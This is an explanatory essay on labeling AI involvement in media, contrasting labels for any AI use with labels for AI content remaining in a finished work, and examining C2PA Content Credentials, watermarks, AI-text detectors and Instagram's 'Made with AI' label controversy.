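# Labeling AI involvement: recording every use of AI, or only what remains in the finished work

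## The two things an AI label can mean

An AI label is a notice from the maker or publisher of a work, such as a photograph, an article or a program, that artificial intelligence had a part in it. Platforms, publishers, schools and lawmakers ask for these labels either because somebody used an AI tool while making the work or because the finished work still contains something an AI tool made. Often both are true and the difference goes unnoticed. But a photographer might use AI to generate a wider background for a portrait, decide that it looks wrong, and crop the picture back to its original frame. The photographer used AI, but it would be false to label the picture as containing AI content, since every remaining pixel came from the camera.

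*Photoshop forces AI-generated label even after AI layers are removed or hidden* (ThioJoe, 2026), a bug report on Adobe's user forum, describes copying a project that carried an AI notice, deleting every layer and adding one blank white layer. The notice still appeared on export. Whether that is a bug depends on whether the notice is meant to record how the file was made or describe what it now contains. In *Photoshop forcing Content Credentials on ALL exports*, a forum thread started by ahweber (2026), another user, D Fosse, explained that Content Credentials (signed editing records that travel with an image) register only that someone used the tool and don't track what happened to the file afterwards. ahweber wanted the label to describe the file itself, and replied that once someone takes the ball out of a box, it is inaccurate to say that there is a ball in the box.

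### Process labels and output labels

A *process label* applies when someone used an AI tool at any point in making a work, whatever became of the tool's output. An *output label* applies when AI-made material is present in the finished work, usually above some minimum. Let *H* be the set of AI uses in the making of a work, *O* the finished work, and *S* the part of *O* that came from AI, or its surviving AI content. Then the two rules are:

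- process label: *H* is not empty
- output label: *S* / *O* > *t*

Here *S* / *O* is a share of the work, measured in whatever unit suits it (words, pixels, lines of code), and *t* is the threshold, the amount of AI content below which a scheme requires no label. If *S* is not empty, *H* can't be empty, provided that *H* counts everyone's AI uses, including those of the agency that sold the photographer a stock image. So every work that deserves an output label also deserves a process label. Works whose makers used AI but kept little or nothing of what it produced deserve only a process label.

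The percentage of a work that AI changed is a poor threshold for labeling on its own. It could require a label for harmless noise reduction, which can alter every pixel of a frame, but not for a deceptive face swap that changes only a twentieth of it. In *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, a study of European labeling rules, Sekwenz (2026) lists noise reduction, automated subtitles and color correction as AI edits that may not need a visible label, and argues that labeling should depend on whether AI "materially changes the communicative status of content".

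### Four combinations of record and content

*H* is what really happened. A labeling scheme has to work from whatever part of *H* somebody recorded, which leaves four possible situations.

| | AI content remains in the work | No AI content remains |
|---|---|---|
| **AI use on record** | A report written in an editor that logs every AI edit, with some of those passages still in it | The cropped portrait, with the generation step in its file history |
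| **No AI use on record** | An essay with two paragraphs pasted from a chatbot that keeps no log the teacher can see | A poem by someone who used no AI, or by someone who asked a chatbot for titles and rejected them all |

Both labels fit the report and the essay, but only the process label fits the portrait. The essay is difficult for anyone who relies on records, because it will get neither label unless the student volunteers one. Software that logs the writing process only partly solves this problem. *Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a writing platform that logs typing, pasting and the use of its built-in AI assistant. In such a log, a paragraph pasted from an outside chatbot would look much like one pasted from the student's own notes. If the student read the chatbot's answer off a phone and typed it in, the log would show ordinary typing.

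A program can also fail to record some of the AI uses that happen within it. ThioJoe noticed that Photoshop's "generate image" function triggered the AI notice, while generative fill, also an AI function, did not seem to. Of the two poets, only the one who asked for titles falls under a process rule, and nobody else could know that.

### What it means for AI content to survive

The definition of *S* as the part that "came from AI" doesn't specify what counts as coming from AI. The narrowest reading includes only literal material, such as a sentence, a patch of pixels or a line of code exactly as the tool produced it. A wider reading also includes rewritten material, such as an AI paragraph that an author has put into other words. The widest also includes ideas, such as a plot or an argument that the author got from a chatbot and then wrote up alone. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for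 Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, points out that a passage may rely on conceptual help from AI without containing any sentences copied from it.

Database researchers have faced a similar problem. *Why and Where* (Buneman and Tan, 2001) distinguishes "where" provenance, the location from which a database query extracted a piece of data, from "why" provenance, the source data that influenced the result. A pasted AI paragraph has "where" provenance, but a plot borrowed from an AI has only "why" provenance, so a search for matching text won't find it.

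*Decoupling Content and Expression* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2025) sorts texts by who supplied the content and who supplied the wording, then defines three detection tasks. The strictest covers any text with AI content or AI wording, the next covers only texts with AI content, and the loosest covers only texts that a model wrote from scratch. If a student writes an essay and has an AI polish it, only the strictest task counts the essay as a positive case.

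The two meanings can lead to very different labels on real texts. In *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 17 computer science graduate students and faculty members wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories, without seeing the originals. Pangram 4, a commercial detector that responds to wording, flagged 8 percent of these stories as AI. The team's own detector, also called IdeaLens, works from an outline of a text's content and flagged 68 percent. When a model wrote documents from full human outlines, Pangram flagged 92.4 percent and IdeaLens flagged 6.8 percent. Both detectors make mistakes, but ordinary errors don't produce this kind of reversal.

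The same ambiguity arose in a newspaper dispute that Rajendhran and colleagues recount. In August 2026, Pangram rated a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100 percent AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," Druckenmiller responded. Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's editorial pages, defended the piece because it gave the author's genuine opinion. Gigot was talking about the op-ed's ideas, while Pangram had assessed its wording. IdeaLens classed the ideas as AI-generated too, though its makers add that a model's prediction is not direct evidence of how Druckenmiller worked.

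In peer review, there is a good case for caring mostly about ideas. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, imagine a reviewer who reads a paper closely, finds the step where a proof fails and a baseline run with the wrong settings, and asks a language model to expand these notes into a full review. The reviewer has contributed everything the conference wanted from a reviewer, even though the model wrote nearly all the words.

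Even a complete history doesn't determine *S* / *O*, because the result also depends on how matches are counted. Thirteen climate scientists used Google's Gemini to write an assessment of the stability of a system of Atlantic Ocean currents, in an editor that kept all 104 versions. Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, compared the AI's draft with the final text sentence by sentence, and counted a match wherever a final sentence expressed a theme or concept from the draft. They report that most of the AI-generated content stayed in, and that the scientists contributed 58.3 percent of the final report. Both can be true because the section drafts grew from 3,475 words to 8,269 during editing, so most of the AI's content could remain and still make up less than half of the report. On these figures, the report would need an output label if the threshold were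 one quarter, but not if it were one half. Counting only sentences that survived word for word would presumably give the AI a smaller share.

### Why neither fact yields the other

Readers can't tell what remains in a work from a log of AI uses alone. The entry for a generated background is the same whether the photographer kept the background or cropped it out. Xexéo describes the stock sentence "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript" as "often true but weak". Sharma and colleagues observe that the same reported use can describe either an author who submits whatever a one-line prompt returns or one who supplied a fully formed argument.

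Inferring how AI was used from the finished text is no easier. Zhu and colleagues list four histories that detectors cannot reliably identify: a human draft that AI polished, a human draft that AI translated, a human text that merely reads like AI, and an AI draft that a human polished. Rajendhran and colleagues found that Pangram 4 flagged 54.6 percent of one set of human essays as AI after a language model had made only minor corrections to them.

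Sharma and colleagues try to estimate the human share of a text's content without a log. Their method removes content from a document step by step, has a model rebuild the document from what is left, and stops when the rebuilt version is at least as predictable to the model as one written from the task description alone. If a fraction *i*/*K* of the content is left at that point, the document scores 1 − *i*/*K*. A high score means that the text contains a lot that the model would not have produced unprompted. The score measures originality against one model's defaults, so a person who wrote a conventional essay alone could score as low as a chatbot.

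Asking the author is of limited help, because people can misremember what AI contributed. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought up ideas and wrote a sentence about each, using a chatbot for some of the work. A week later, they were asked which parts were their own and which came from the chatbot. Compared with work done entirely alone, the odds of correctly naming an idea's source were 95 percent lower when AI supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence, and 86 percent lower when the participant supplied the idea and AI wrote the sentence. (These are odds, so people were not wrong 95 percent of the time.) When work is mixed in this way, an output label depends on the author's memory.

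An exact output label therefore usually needs a process record that follows material from the tool into the finished work, and such a record is fairly hard to keep. The easy exceptions are extreme cases, such as an image that came entirely from a generator and still carries the generator's mark.

### An invented example

Suppose that of 1,000 works, 800 were made with some use of AI and 300 still contain AI content. If everyone obeys a process rule, which requires a label for any use of AI, 800 works carry a label. Readers who take the label to mean "contains AI content" are wrong about 500 of those 800, or 62.5 percent. The 200 unlabeled works are free of AI, so in this example a missing label is more informative than a label.

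Suppose an output rule requires a label for any AI content that remains in the finished work, but only half of the 300 makers declare it. All 150 labels are correct, but 150 of the 850 unlabeled works also contain AI content, so a reader who assumes an unlabeled work has no AI content is wrong about 18 percent of the time.

That comparison favors the process rule by assuming that everyone complies with it. Suppose only half of the 800 AI users declare their use, and those who kept AI material are as honest as those who discarded it. Then 400 works carry a process label, and 250 of them contain no AI content. Of the 600 unlabeled works, 150, or a quarter, do contain some. Readers who take the label to mean that a work contains AI content are still wrong about 62.5 percent of labeled works. Better compliance would not lower that rate, because the error comes from how readers interpret the label.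 Experiments would have to establish how they actually interpret it.

### Evidence and tests

Tool logs are records that an AI program or an editor keeps of its own use. Metadata are data that describe other data, such as the date and camera model in a photograph's file. Signed metadata add a digital signature, a cryptographic value that lets anyone check who issued the data and whether they have changed since. A watermark is embedded in the content itself, in the pixels or the choice of words, and needs no separate channel, according to NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards agency. A robust watermark can therefore remain after a platform strips out the metadata. Detectors estimate from the finished work alone whether AI made it. A self-declaration is the author's own statement, so its accuracy depends on the author's honesty and memory.

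Programmers can also record AI involvement in Git, a widely used program for tracking versions of source code. Git stores a project's history as a chain of commits, which are saved points that each have an author, a date and a message. The message can end with structured lines called trailers. Git's manual gives the example of "Signed-off-by" followed by a name and an email address. Some tools and projects now use trailers to name an AI assistant.

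Four tests help in judging any scheme that rests on this evidence. The first is how often it leads to false disclosure, a label that reports AI involvement that did not occur or was of a different kind than the wording suggests. The second is reader trust, which concerns what people conclude from a label and from the lack of one. The third is audit value, which is how much an outsider with access to the records could confirm later. The fourth is gaming, which covers the easy ways around a rule. An author under an output rule for literal text can paraphrase an AI draft until no original sentence is left, and an author under a process rule can open the chatbot on a phone.

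## Content Credentials: a signed editing history for images

Content Credentials, the records behind ahweber's complaint about Photoshop, follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. It has more than 500 members, according to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026). Cameras, phones, image generators and editing programs can all write the records. They mainly record the process of making an image, but the standard also has optional fields for marking where in a picture an AI edit was made. Software could use those fields to work out whether anything AI-made remains.

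### How a camera or editor writes the record

When a camera that supports the standard takes a photograph, its software writes a set of assertions, or statements about the file. One might give the camera model and the time. Another lists actions, such as creating or cropping the picture. A third contains a hash of the image, a short value that the software computes from the file's bytes and that changes if any byte does. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the technical specification, calls this hash a hard binding because it ties the record to one exact file.

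The software then lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key. The assertions, the claim and the signature make up a manifest, which is usually stored in the image file. To check it, a viewer's software verifies the signature, confirms that the assertions match the claim, and hashes the image again, skipping the bytes of the manifest. If someone has changed a pixel without adding a new manifest, the new hash won't match the recorded one and the check fails.

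The signatures rely on X.509 certificates, which secure websites also use, because C2PA preferred established technologies to new ones (C2PA, 2025). A certificate identifies the company or device that signed, but it can't show that the signed statements are true. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, a guide for developers, separates "created" assertions, which the signer stands behind, from "gathered" ones, which the software passes along. Anything a person types in belongs with the gathered assertions. If a photographer writes "no AI used" into the file, the signature protects that sentence from tampering, but the signer does not vouch for it.

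Every manifest's list of actions must begin with either "created" or "opened". A camera or an image generator writes "created", and an editor that loads an existing picture writes "opened". Other entries have names such as "edited", "cropped", "placed" (for pasting in another picture) and "removed" (for taking one out again). Version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* doesn't specify the order of entries after the first, so a viewer can't assume that the last entry describes the last edit. Recording a time for each entry is optional.

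Another optional field lets the signer state that the list is complete. Without that statement, a viewer may assume that somebody did other things to the picture, so a manifest with no record of AI use is weak evidence that nobody used AI.

An editor also records the files it started from, which the standard calls ingredients. An ingredient can be the parent of the new picture (the file somebody opened), a component of it (a picture somebody pasted in) or an input to a computation (such as a prompt). If a parent has its own manifests, the editor normally copies them into the new file, so the history grows with every round of editing.

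### The codes for AI and human work

AI involvement appears in this record through the digital source type, a code from a list that the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) maintains for news media. A "created" action has to have one. When someone changes an existing picture with generative AI, at least one later action or ingredient has to have one too, according to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a white paper from July 2026. These are the main codes for pictures:

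| Code | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| digitalCapture | Media from a camera or other recording device | An ordinary photograph |
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | Media that an AI model made entirely | An image from a text prompt |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Existing media that someone corrected, extended or combined with AI output | A photograph with an AI-made background |
| compositeSynthetic | A mix of several elements, at least one of them synthetic | A collage with one generated figure |
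| humanEdits | Changes that people made with non-generative tools | Manual color correction |

Each action can have its own code, so a file can distinguish a camera original from a later AI edit. But the codes don't show how much of the image was changed. Using AI to repair a speck of dust would get the same code as using it to replace the whole sky, so the codes alone can't support a label that applies only when the amount of AI content in the finished image passes a threshold.

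It is also easy to mistake a code that describes one step for a description of the whole picture. In one of the white paper's examples, someone opens an existing picture and enhances it with an AI tool, and the "enhanced" action has the code for media that AI made entirely. Software that looked for this code anywhere in the file, without checking which action it belonged to, would conclude that a model had generated the whole picture. (Meta has used this kind of metadata to decide which uploads to label, with disputed results for retouched photographs.)

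In another of the examples, a model generates a picture, a person edits it by hand, and the newest manifest contains only "opened" and an edit with the code humanEdits. Software that read only the newest manifest would make the opposite mistake, missing that the picture came from a model.

### Marking the part that AI changed

The white paper recommends, but does not require, that editors record which part of a file AI changed. The editor adds a "changes" field to the action, with one or more regions of interest. In a picture, a region can be a rectangle, a circle or a polygon. In a document, it can be a run of paragraphs or a box on a page, and in audio or video it can be a span of time. Editors can combine these types of region. In one example, AI replaced a speaker's face in a video, and the record marks both the time span, from 32.5 to 47 seconds, and a rectangle covering 30 percent of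 the frame's width and 45 percent of its height.

Regions can be used to estimate the share of AI content in a picture. In another example, AI removes a tree from the background of a photograph, and the editor marks a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 pixels high. If the photograph measured 1,600 by 1,000 pixels, the rectangle would cover about 10 percent of it. An output label with a 5 percent threshold would then apply, but one with a 25 percent threshold would not. The true share would be smaller if the editor drew the rectangle loosely around the tree, and larger if the AI tool also altered pixels outside the rectangle, as tools that regenerate the whole frame can do.

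Editors may leave the field out, since some tools don't work in clearly defined regions. The file then records that AI changed the image, but not where.

Version 2.4 of the specification includes an AI disclosure assertion, which an editor can attach to an action or an ingredient. The assertion is optional, and its only required field is the type of model. An editor can also add the model's name, an identifier, a scientific subject area and the level of human oversight. Google's code for writing the assertion lists three oversight levels: "fully_autonomous", "prompt_guided" and "human_validated". None of them indicates how much of the model's output remains in the finished image. A photographer could generate a background, check it carefully and later crop it out, and "human_validated" would still be correct.

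An editor can also record what went into the model, listing each prompt, reference image or set of parameters as a separate input ingredient, and it can embed the text of the prompt in the file. This is optional too, and the white paper warns that prompts may contain personal information. In Buneman and Tan's terms, a region records "where" provenance and a prompt records "why" provenance. But the input category only covers material that someone fed into a computational process. If a painter looked at an AI sketch and painted a new picture by hand, the sketch would not fit any of the three ingredient categories.

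### A removed tree and a crop

Suppose that a photographer takes the 1,600 by 1,000 picture, removes the tree with AI, and later crops off the left half. The white paper's rectangle begins 320 pixels from the left edge and ends at 735, so it lies entirely within the half that the photographer discards. If the camera, the AI editor and the cropping program each sign a manifest, the finished file contains this history:

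| Manifest | Opening action | Later action | Picture that its hash matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Created (digitalCapture) | None | The original, 1,600 by 1,000 |
| AI edit | Opened, with the original as parent | Edited (compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia), with the rectangle | The version without the tree, 1,600 by 1,000 |
| Crop | Opened, with the treeless version as parent | Cropped | The finished picture, 800 by 1,000 |

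The AI-edit manifest still records a rectangle of AI content, which is accurate for the version it describes. The crop manifest doesn't mention AI, so nothing in the file shows whether any AI content remains. A viewer also can't check the AI-edit manifest against its picture, because the file no longer contains that picture. Version 2.3 of the specification notes that software cannot validate hard bindings for ingredients. It can only confirm that nobody has tampered with the old manifest.

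To find out whether anything AI-made remains, the viewer's software needs the AI rectangle and the crop window, meaning the area that the photographer kept, in the same coordinates. AI content remains if the two overlap. The rectangle runs from 320 to 735 horizontally and the crop window runs from 800 to 1,600, so the width of the overlap is:

max(0, min(735, 1600) − max(320, 800)) = max(0, −65) = 0

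The finished picture therefore deserves a process label but not an output label.

The file might not contain the crop window, because a "cropped" action only has to record that someone cropped the picture. Older versions of the standard let an editing program tag a region as the area left after a crop, but C2PA has since deprecated that tag. The best remaining place for the crop window is probably the entry for the parent picture. Version 2.2 recommends that when an editing program uses only part of an ingredient, it should record which part. If the program doesn't do so, an investigator could look for a stored thumbnail of the parent and work out by eye where the finished picture fits into it.

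Even with both sets of coordinates, the answer is reliable only if the rectangle covers everything the AI changed, the lists of actions are complete, and nobody copied pixels out of the rectangle, for instance by cloning a patch of AI-made grass onto another part of the lawn. If the photographer also rotated the picture before cropping it, the software would have to rotate the rectangle too.

Many files will also have fewer manifests than this one. C2PA's implementation guidance advises developers to create manifests as rarely as possible, such as on export, because signing takes resources and short histories are easier to check. If the photographer removed the tree and cropped the picture in one session, a single manifest could list both actions in no particular order, so a viewer might not know whether the editor had measured the rectangle before or after the crop.

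This could lead to a false disclosure that looks precise. The white paper suggests that display software could draw a visible overlay on the marked area. The cropped picture is 800 pixels wide, so a rectangle from 320 to 735 still fits inside it, and software that used the coordinates unchanged would highlight an area that came entirely from the camera. Percentages wouldn't help, because they keep a region in the right place when someone resizes a picture but not when someone crops it.

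The standard's "removed" action comes closest to recording that AI content is gone. It applies when someone removes a component they pasted in earlier, so it would cover a generated figure on a layer that the photographer later deleted. It doesn't cover the tree, because the AI fill changed the photograph's own pixels and was never a separate ingredient.

A better solution would be for the editing program to check for surviving AI regions on export, when it still has the layers and the crop window, and write the result into the file. Developers can already define custom assertions that could hold this result, although other companies' software wouldn't be able to interpret them.

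### Shortened and replaced histories

Most people will never look at this much detail. Version 2.3 describes four levels of display, from a sign that Content Credentials are present to a forensic tool that shows everything. A casual viewer of the cropped photograph would probably see a summary that mentions AI, unless the software automatically compared the rectangle with the crop window.

The white paper also describes software that prunes or summarizes part of a file's history but keeps the key information about AI. For the cropped photograph, the software could drop the AI-edit manifest and instead put a source type on the entry for the parent picture. The file would then record that somebody had modified the parent with AI, but not where. Without the rectangle, nobody could calculate from the file that the crop had removed all of the AI content, so the process label would remain but the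 evidence for withdrawing it would be lost.

A publisher can go further and replace the whole history. C2PA generally advises against this in its guidance, but accepts that a publisher may want to remove all details of how a picture was taken and edited, leaving only its own publishing information. If the AI-filled rectangle were still in the picture, readers would lose the only record of it.

### Watermarks in the pixels

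A generator adds a watermark such as Google's SynthID by slightly changing the pixels in a pattern that people can't see but a detector can find. Because the pattern is part of the pixels, it is more direct evidence of what AI output remains in the image than a list of past actions is. Companies can use watermarks to meet legal duties to mark AI output, such as those in the EU.

How well this works for the cropped photograph depends on how much of the picture the AI tool watermarked. If it watermarked only the filled rectangle, the crop would remove the watermark along with the fill, and a detector would correctly find nothing. If it watermarked the whole exported picture, the remaining half could still test positive, even though the tool had changed nothing in that half except to add the watermark. A positive result shows that an AI tool processed the pixels, but not necessarily that it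 generated them.

Google designed SynthID's image watermark to survive ordinary changes such as cropping, resizing and compression, but deliberate removal is harder to withstand. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) cites 2025 research in which attacks, such as having another model regenerate a picture, erased up to 99 percent of a watermark's signal. It also cites studies in which researchers forged watermarks on human work. The 99 percent figure is the worst case from attacks on watermarks in general, not an estimate of how often SynthID fails after normal editing.

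The same paper reports that Meta's Stable Signature watermark stays in a generated image no matter how much an artist fine-tunes it, while SynthID's text watermark becomes much harder to detect after someone extensively rewrites or translates the text. The claim about Stable Signature is hard to reconcile with the removal studies and probably holds only for moderate edits. Still, neither watermark fades in proportion to the human work, so signal strength is a poor measure of how much AI content is left.

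Germani and Spitale's main objection would apply even to a watermark that nobody could remove. They argue that a watermark encodes only which model produced the content. If a platform turns it into a visible "AI-generated" label, readers don't learn how much AI contributed, what it was for, or whether anyone checked the result, and they may trust unlabeled pictures too much. They give the example of an artist who generates some concepts, paints over prints of them and assembles the pieces by hand. A durable watermark would attribute the finished work to the model, and a fragile one would disappear. They would prefer a short statement from the author about what AI did and who verified the result.

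A statement about the process does seem better for the artist, but such a statement helps only if it covers what happened to the AI's output. For the cropped photograph, "I removed a tree with AI and then cropped out that area" would give readers everything they need, but "edited with AI" would mislead them in the same way as the pruned history.

The proposal is weaker against people who want to deceive. Someone who passes off a generated picture as a photograph won't write an honest statement about it. A watermark doesn't need their cooperation, although they could remove it or choose a model that doesn't add one. Germani and Spitale accept that watermarks are useful for catching bots and spam, and that process transparency "cannot scale to billions of objects". Against deceptive individuals, they mostly rely on teaching readers to evaluate sources and claims.

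Their premise also doesn't hold for every watermark. C2PA's guidance describes watermarks containing an identifier that software can use to look up a picture's manifests in an online repository. Such a watermark can lead to a full editing history, so a platform doesn't have to choose between watermarks and information about how a picture was made.

### Lost records and false signatures

Repositories are useful because manifests often go missing. Social media sites commonly resize or re-encode uploads, and C2PA's guidance acknowledges that platforms that don't support the standard may routinely remove or corrupt the metadata. Taking a screenshot or resaving the image in a program that ignores Content Credentials has the same effect, so anyone can hide an AI edit from this system in seconds.

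If a picture has no watermark, software can try to find its manifests with a fingerprint, a value computed from the picture's appearance that should still match after small changes. For a cropped picture, the search might return the history of the uncropped version, including its AI rectangle. Version 2.2 warns that the hash in a recovered manifest will usually not match the file, and the guidance recommends that a person review any fingerprint match.

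Someone could also remove a manifest and sign a new one. The guidance gives the example of Mallory, who takes Alice's old video of civil unrest and attaches a false record to present it as recent. A news producer finds Alice's original manifest in a repository, sees that its timestamp is earlier, and decides not to trust Mallory's version. This defense works only if Alice stored a copy of her manifest in the repository.

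A real camera can sign a false record. In September 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that Nikon's Z6III would sign pictures it had not taken. Its multiple-exposure mode could combine a new exposure with an existing file from the memory card, including one from another camera or an image generator, and the camera signed the result as its own photograph. Nikon suspended its authenticity service and revoked the certificates it had issued. This stopped people from relying on the faulty signatures, but it couldn't separate the genuine pictures from the fakes, because the cameras had signed both in the same way.

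*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the C2PA specifications, concludes that people should not yet rely on the standard for high-stakes uses such as journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. This caution seems most important when a record is used to show that a picture is genuine, because a forger would want to fake such a record. People have less reason to fake a record of AI use, except to discredit someone else's picture.

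### When ordinary photographs carry a label too

If only AI-edited pictures carry a label, people may assume unlabeled pictures are genuine. Google tried to avoid this with its Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025. The camera app attaches Content Credentials to every JPEG photo it takes, and Google Photos adds to the record when someone edits one of these pictures, with or without AI. If a picture has no Content Credentials, Google Photos adds them only after an AI edit.

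Readers have to look at what an image's Content Credentials contain, because their presence alone doesn't indicate AI use. If an image has no such record, its history is unknown.

Suppose, for example, that 200 of 1,000 pictures contain AI content and 120 of those still have their labels when readers see them. If only AI pictures get labels, 880 pictures have none, and about 9 percent of these contain AI content. Now suppose that the 800 camera photographs get labels too, and 480 of them keep theirs. Then only 400 pictures have no label, and 20 percent of these contain AI content. Readers also have evidence that 480 of the photographs came from a camera.

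As more cameras adopt the standard, a missing label becomes more suspicious. If 760 of the 800 photographs kept their labels, only 120 pictures would have none, and two thirds of them would contain AI content. The other 40 would be genuine photographs, perhaps from older phones or from websites that strip metadata, but readers would have good statistical reasons to doubt them.

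## Instagram's "Made with AI" label on retouched photographs

In May 2024, Meta began using metadata from editing programs and image generators to label posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Within weeks, photographers complained that Instagram had marked their real photographs "Made with AI". Several had used an AI tool for a small repair, so AI had played some part, but the label seemed to mean that AI had made the picture.

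### From a misleading video to an AI label

The label grew out of a case about a video edited without AI. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a video of President Biden placing an "I Voted" sticker on his granddaughter's shirt, edited so that he seemed to be touching her inappropriately. Meta left the video up because its policy on manipulated media covered only AI-made video of people saying things they had not said. In February 2024, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, agreed that the video didn't break this policy. But it criticized the policy as "inappropriately focused on how content has been created", as Rappler reported.

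The Oversight Board wanted Meta to stop removing manipulated media that broke no other rule, and instead label it as significantly altered and possibly misleading. It also wanted the policy to apply regardless of how the media was altered. Such a label would warn viewers about deception rather than tell them about AI use, so it would be neither a process label nor an output label.

In its published reply, *Altered Video of President Biden*, Meta said it would implement all three of the Board's recommendations in full. The Board had objected to a rule based on how content was made, but the "Made with AI" label Meta announced for ordinary posts was still based on that. Meta would apply it when it detected industry-standard signals of AI or when users declared AI use. It reserved a more prominent label for digitally altered content with a high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter.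 Only the more prominent label could have applied to the Biden video.

### The speck test

In an early complaint, the photographer Peter Yan asked Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, why a real photograph of Mount Fuji had the label. Yan said he had only cleaned up some spots in Photoshop, but he had used a generative tool to remove a trash bin. The complaint prompted the photography news site PetaPixel to run a test, described in *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024). PetaPixel removed a tiny speck from a picture of Istanbul's Galata Tower with Photoshop's generative fill, which replaces a selected area with pixels from an AI model, and Instagram labeled the picture "Made with AI". When PetaPixel removed the speck with the Spot Healing Brush, Content-Aware Fill or the Clone Stamp, the picture looked the same and got no label.

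Suppose the speck measured 20 by 20 pixels in a 1,080-by-1,350 picture. AI content would then make up 400 of 1,458,000 pixels, or about 0.03 percent. A rule covering every use of AI would still require a label, but almost any threshold for AI content in the finished picture would exempt it.

PetaPixel then opened the AI-edited file, copied the picture into a new document and saved it. This time Instagram didn't label it, although the AI-made pixels were still there. ThioJoe had the opposite problem with Photoshop: the notice remained after the AI layers were gone. Both results make sense if the software checks only the file's record, not the picture.

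A month later, PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) reported results for many more tools:

| Uploaded picture | Labeled "Made with AI"? |
|---|---|
| Photograph edited with Generative Fill or Generative Expand | Yes |
| Photograph edited with Generative Remove in Lightroom or Camera Raw | No |
| Photograph edited with Sky Replacement, Neural Filters, AI noise reduction or Super Resolution | No |
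| Image from DALL-E, Adobe Firefly or Meta's own generator | Yes |
| Image from the online version of Stable Diffusion | No |
| Screenshot of an image from Meta's generator, with Meta's visible watermark | No |

A photographer could replace an entire sky with Adobe's AI and get no "Made with AI" label, but would get one for removing a speck of dust with a different Adobe tool.

Results also varied between photographers. PetaPixel's *Instagram's 'Made With AI' Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024) reports that Instagram labeled some of Eric Paré's light paintings from Bolivia's salt flats, even though he had posted a photo of the back of the camera as proof that they were real. Paré had used an AI noise-reduction program, presumably not the Adobe feature that PetaPixel found didn't trigger the label. *Instagram's 'Made with AI' label swapped out for 'AI info'* reports that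 the former White House photographer Pete Souza got the label on a basketball photograph shot on film 40 years earlier. Souza suspected that Adobe's cropping tool and flattening the image's layers had triggered it. If he did nothing else to the picture, the label was false even under a rule that requires disclosing every use of AI.

### Metadata, summary and wording

Part of the fault lay with the editing tools. Generative Fill attached Content Credentials to the file, but Generative Remove, which used the same Firefly technology, left only a brief mention of Firefly in the editing data. Adobe told PetaPixel that Generative Remove was still in early access and would attach Content Credentials once it was generally available. The record of the removed speck was accurate, but other AI edits had no comparable record.

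Meta then reduced any record it found to a single yes-or-no label. Content Credentials can use the source-type codes to distinguish a generated picture from an AI-edited one, but Instagram showed the same words for both. Meta revealed little about how its software read the metadata, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had missed the distinction or ignored it. Andy Parsons of Adobe argued that platforms should label a picture as made with AI only if AI generated all of it, and should let people view the full editing record for everything else. This policy would have satisfied Adobe's customers, many of whom were angry about the labels, but it would also have left a news photograph unlabeled if someone had used generative fill to add a person to it.

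The label's ambiguous wording made things worse. "Made with" can refer to a tool, like the saw used to make a table, or to an ingredient that remains in the product, like the butter in a cake. Viewers could also take "Made with AI" to mean that AI had made the whole picture. A writer for Fstoppers, who got the label after removing a highlight at the edge of a frame, thought it implied this.

### "AI info" and the move to the menu

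On July 1, 2024, Meta announced that it was changing the label to "AI info". According to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*, the company acknowledged that its old labels had appeared on pictures with minor AI retouching and "weren't always aligned with people's expectations". Users could tap the new label for more information, but a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the text behind it would remain the same general description of generative AI, with no details of the tools used on a particular picture.

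Meta mostly fixed the wording by renaming the label to the vaguer "AI info", which isn't a claim that AI made the picture. The label also became vaguer on pictures that AI had made entirely. The renaming didn't change which files had metadata, and Meta still gave edited and generated pictures the same label. Digital Camera World's *Meta updates its "Made with AI" labels after backlash* objected that viewers still couldn't tell a removed speck of dust from an edit that changed what a photograph showed.

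Meta announced a change on September 12, 2024, that addressed part of that problem, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). If its systems detected that someone had used AI only to edit a picture, the label would move from the post to the post's menu. Generated content would keep a visible label, and Meta would show whether the label came from a detected signal or the user's declaration.

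This gave Meta two categories instead of one, and removing the speck of dust no longer led to a conspicuous label. But the "edited" category was still very broad. Data Phoenix noted that it covered both extending a background to fit a new aspect ratio and adding people who were never there. Viewers were now less likely to get a false impression of honest photographs, but Meta had also hidden the label on deceptive edits.

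Few people look for this information. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram displayed the "AI info" label more than 1 trillion times and users tapped it or otherwise acted on it just over 60 million times, or about 6 actions per 100,000 displays. The share of people who ever tapped it must be higher, since each person sees many labels. Still, a label that people have to open a menu to find probably gets even less attention.

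### Why Meta wanted a broad trigger

Meta had reasons to label so much. In its survey of more than 23,000 people in 13 countries, 82 percent favored warning labels on AI content that showed people saying things they had not said. The more than 120 stakeholders it consulted also broadly supported labeling. This is good evidence that people want labels on fabricated speech, but weak evidence that they want one on a landscape photo with a trash bin removed.

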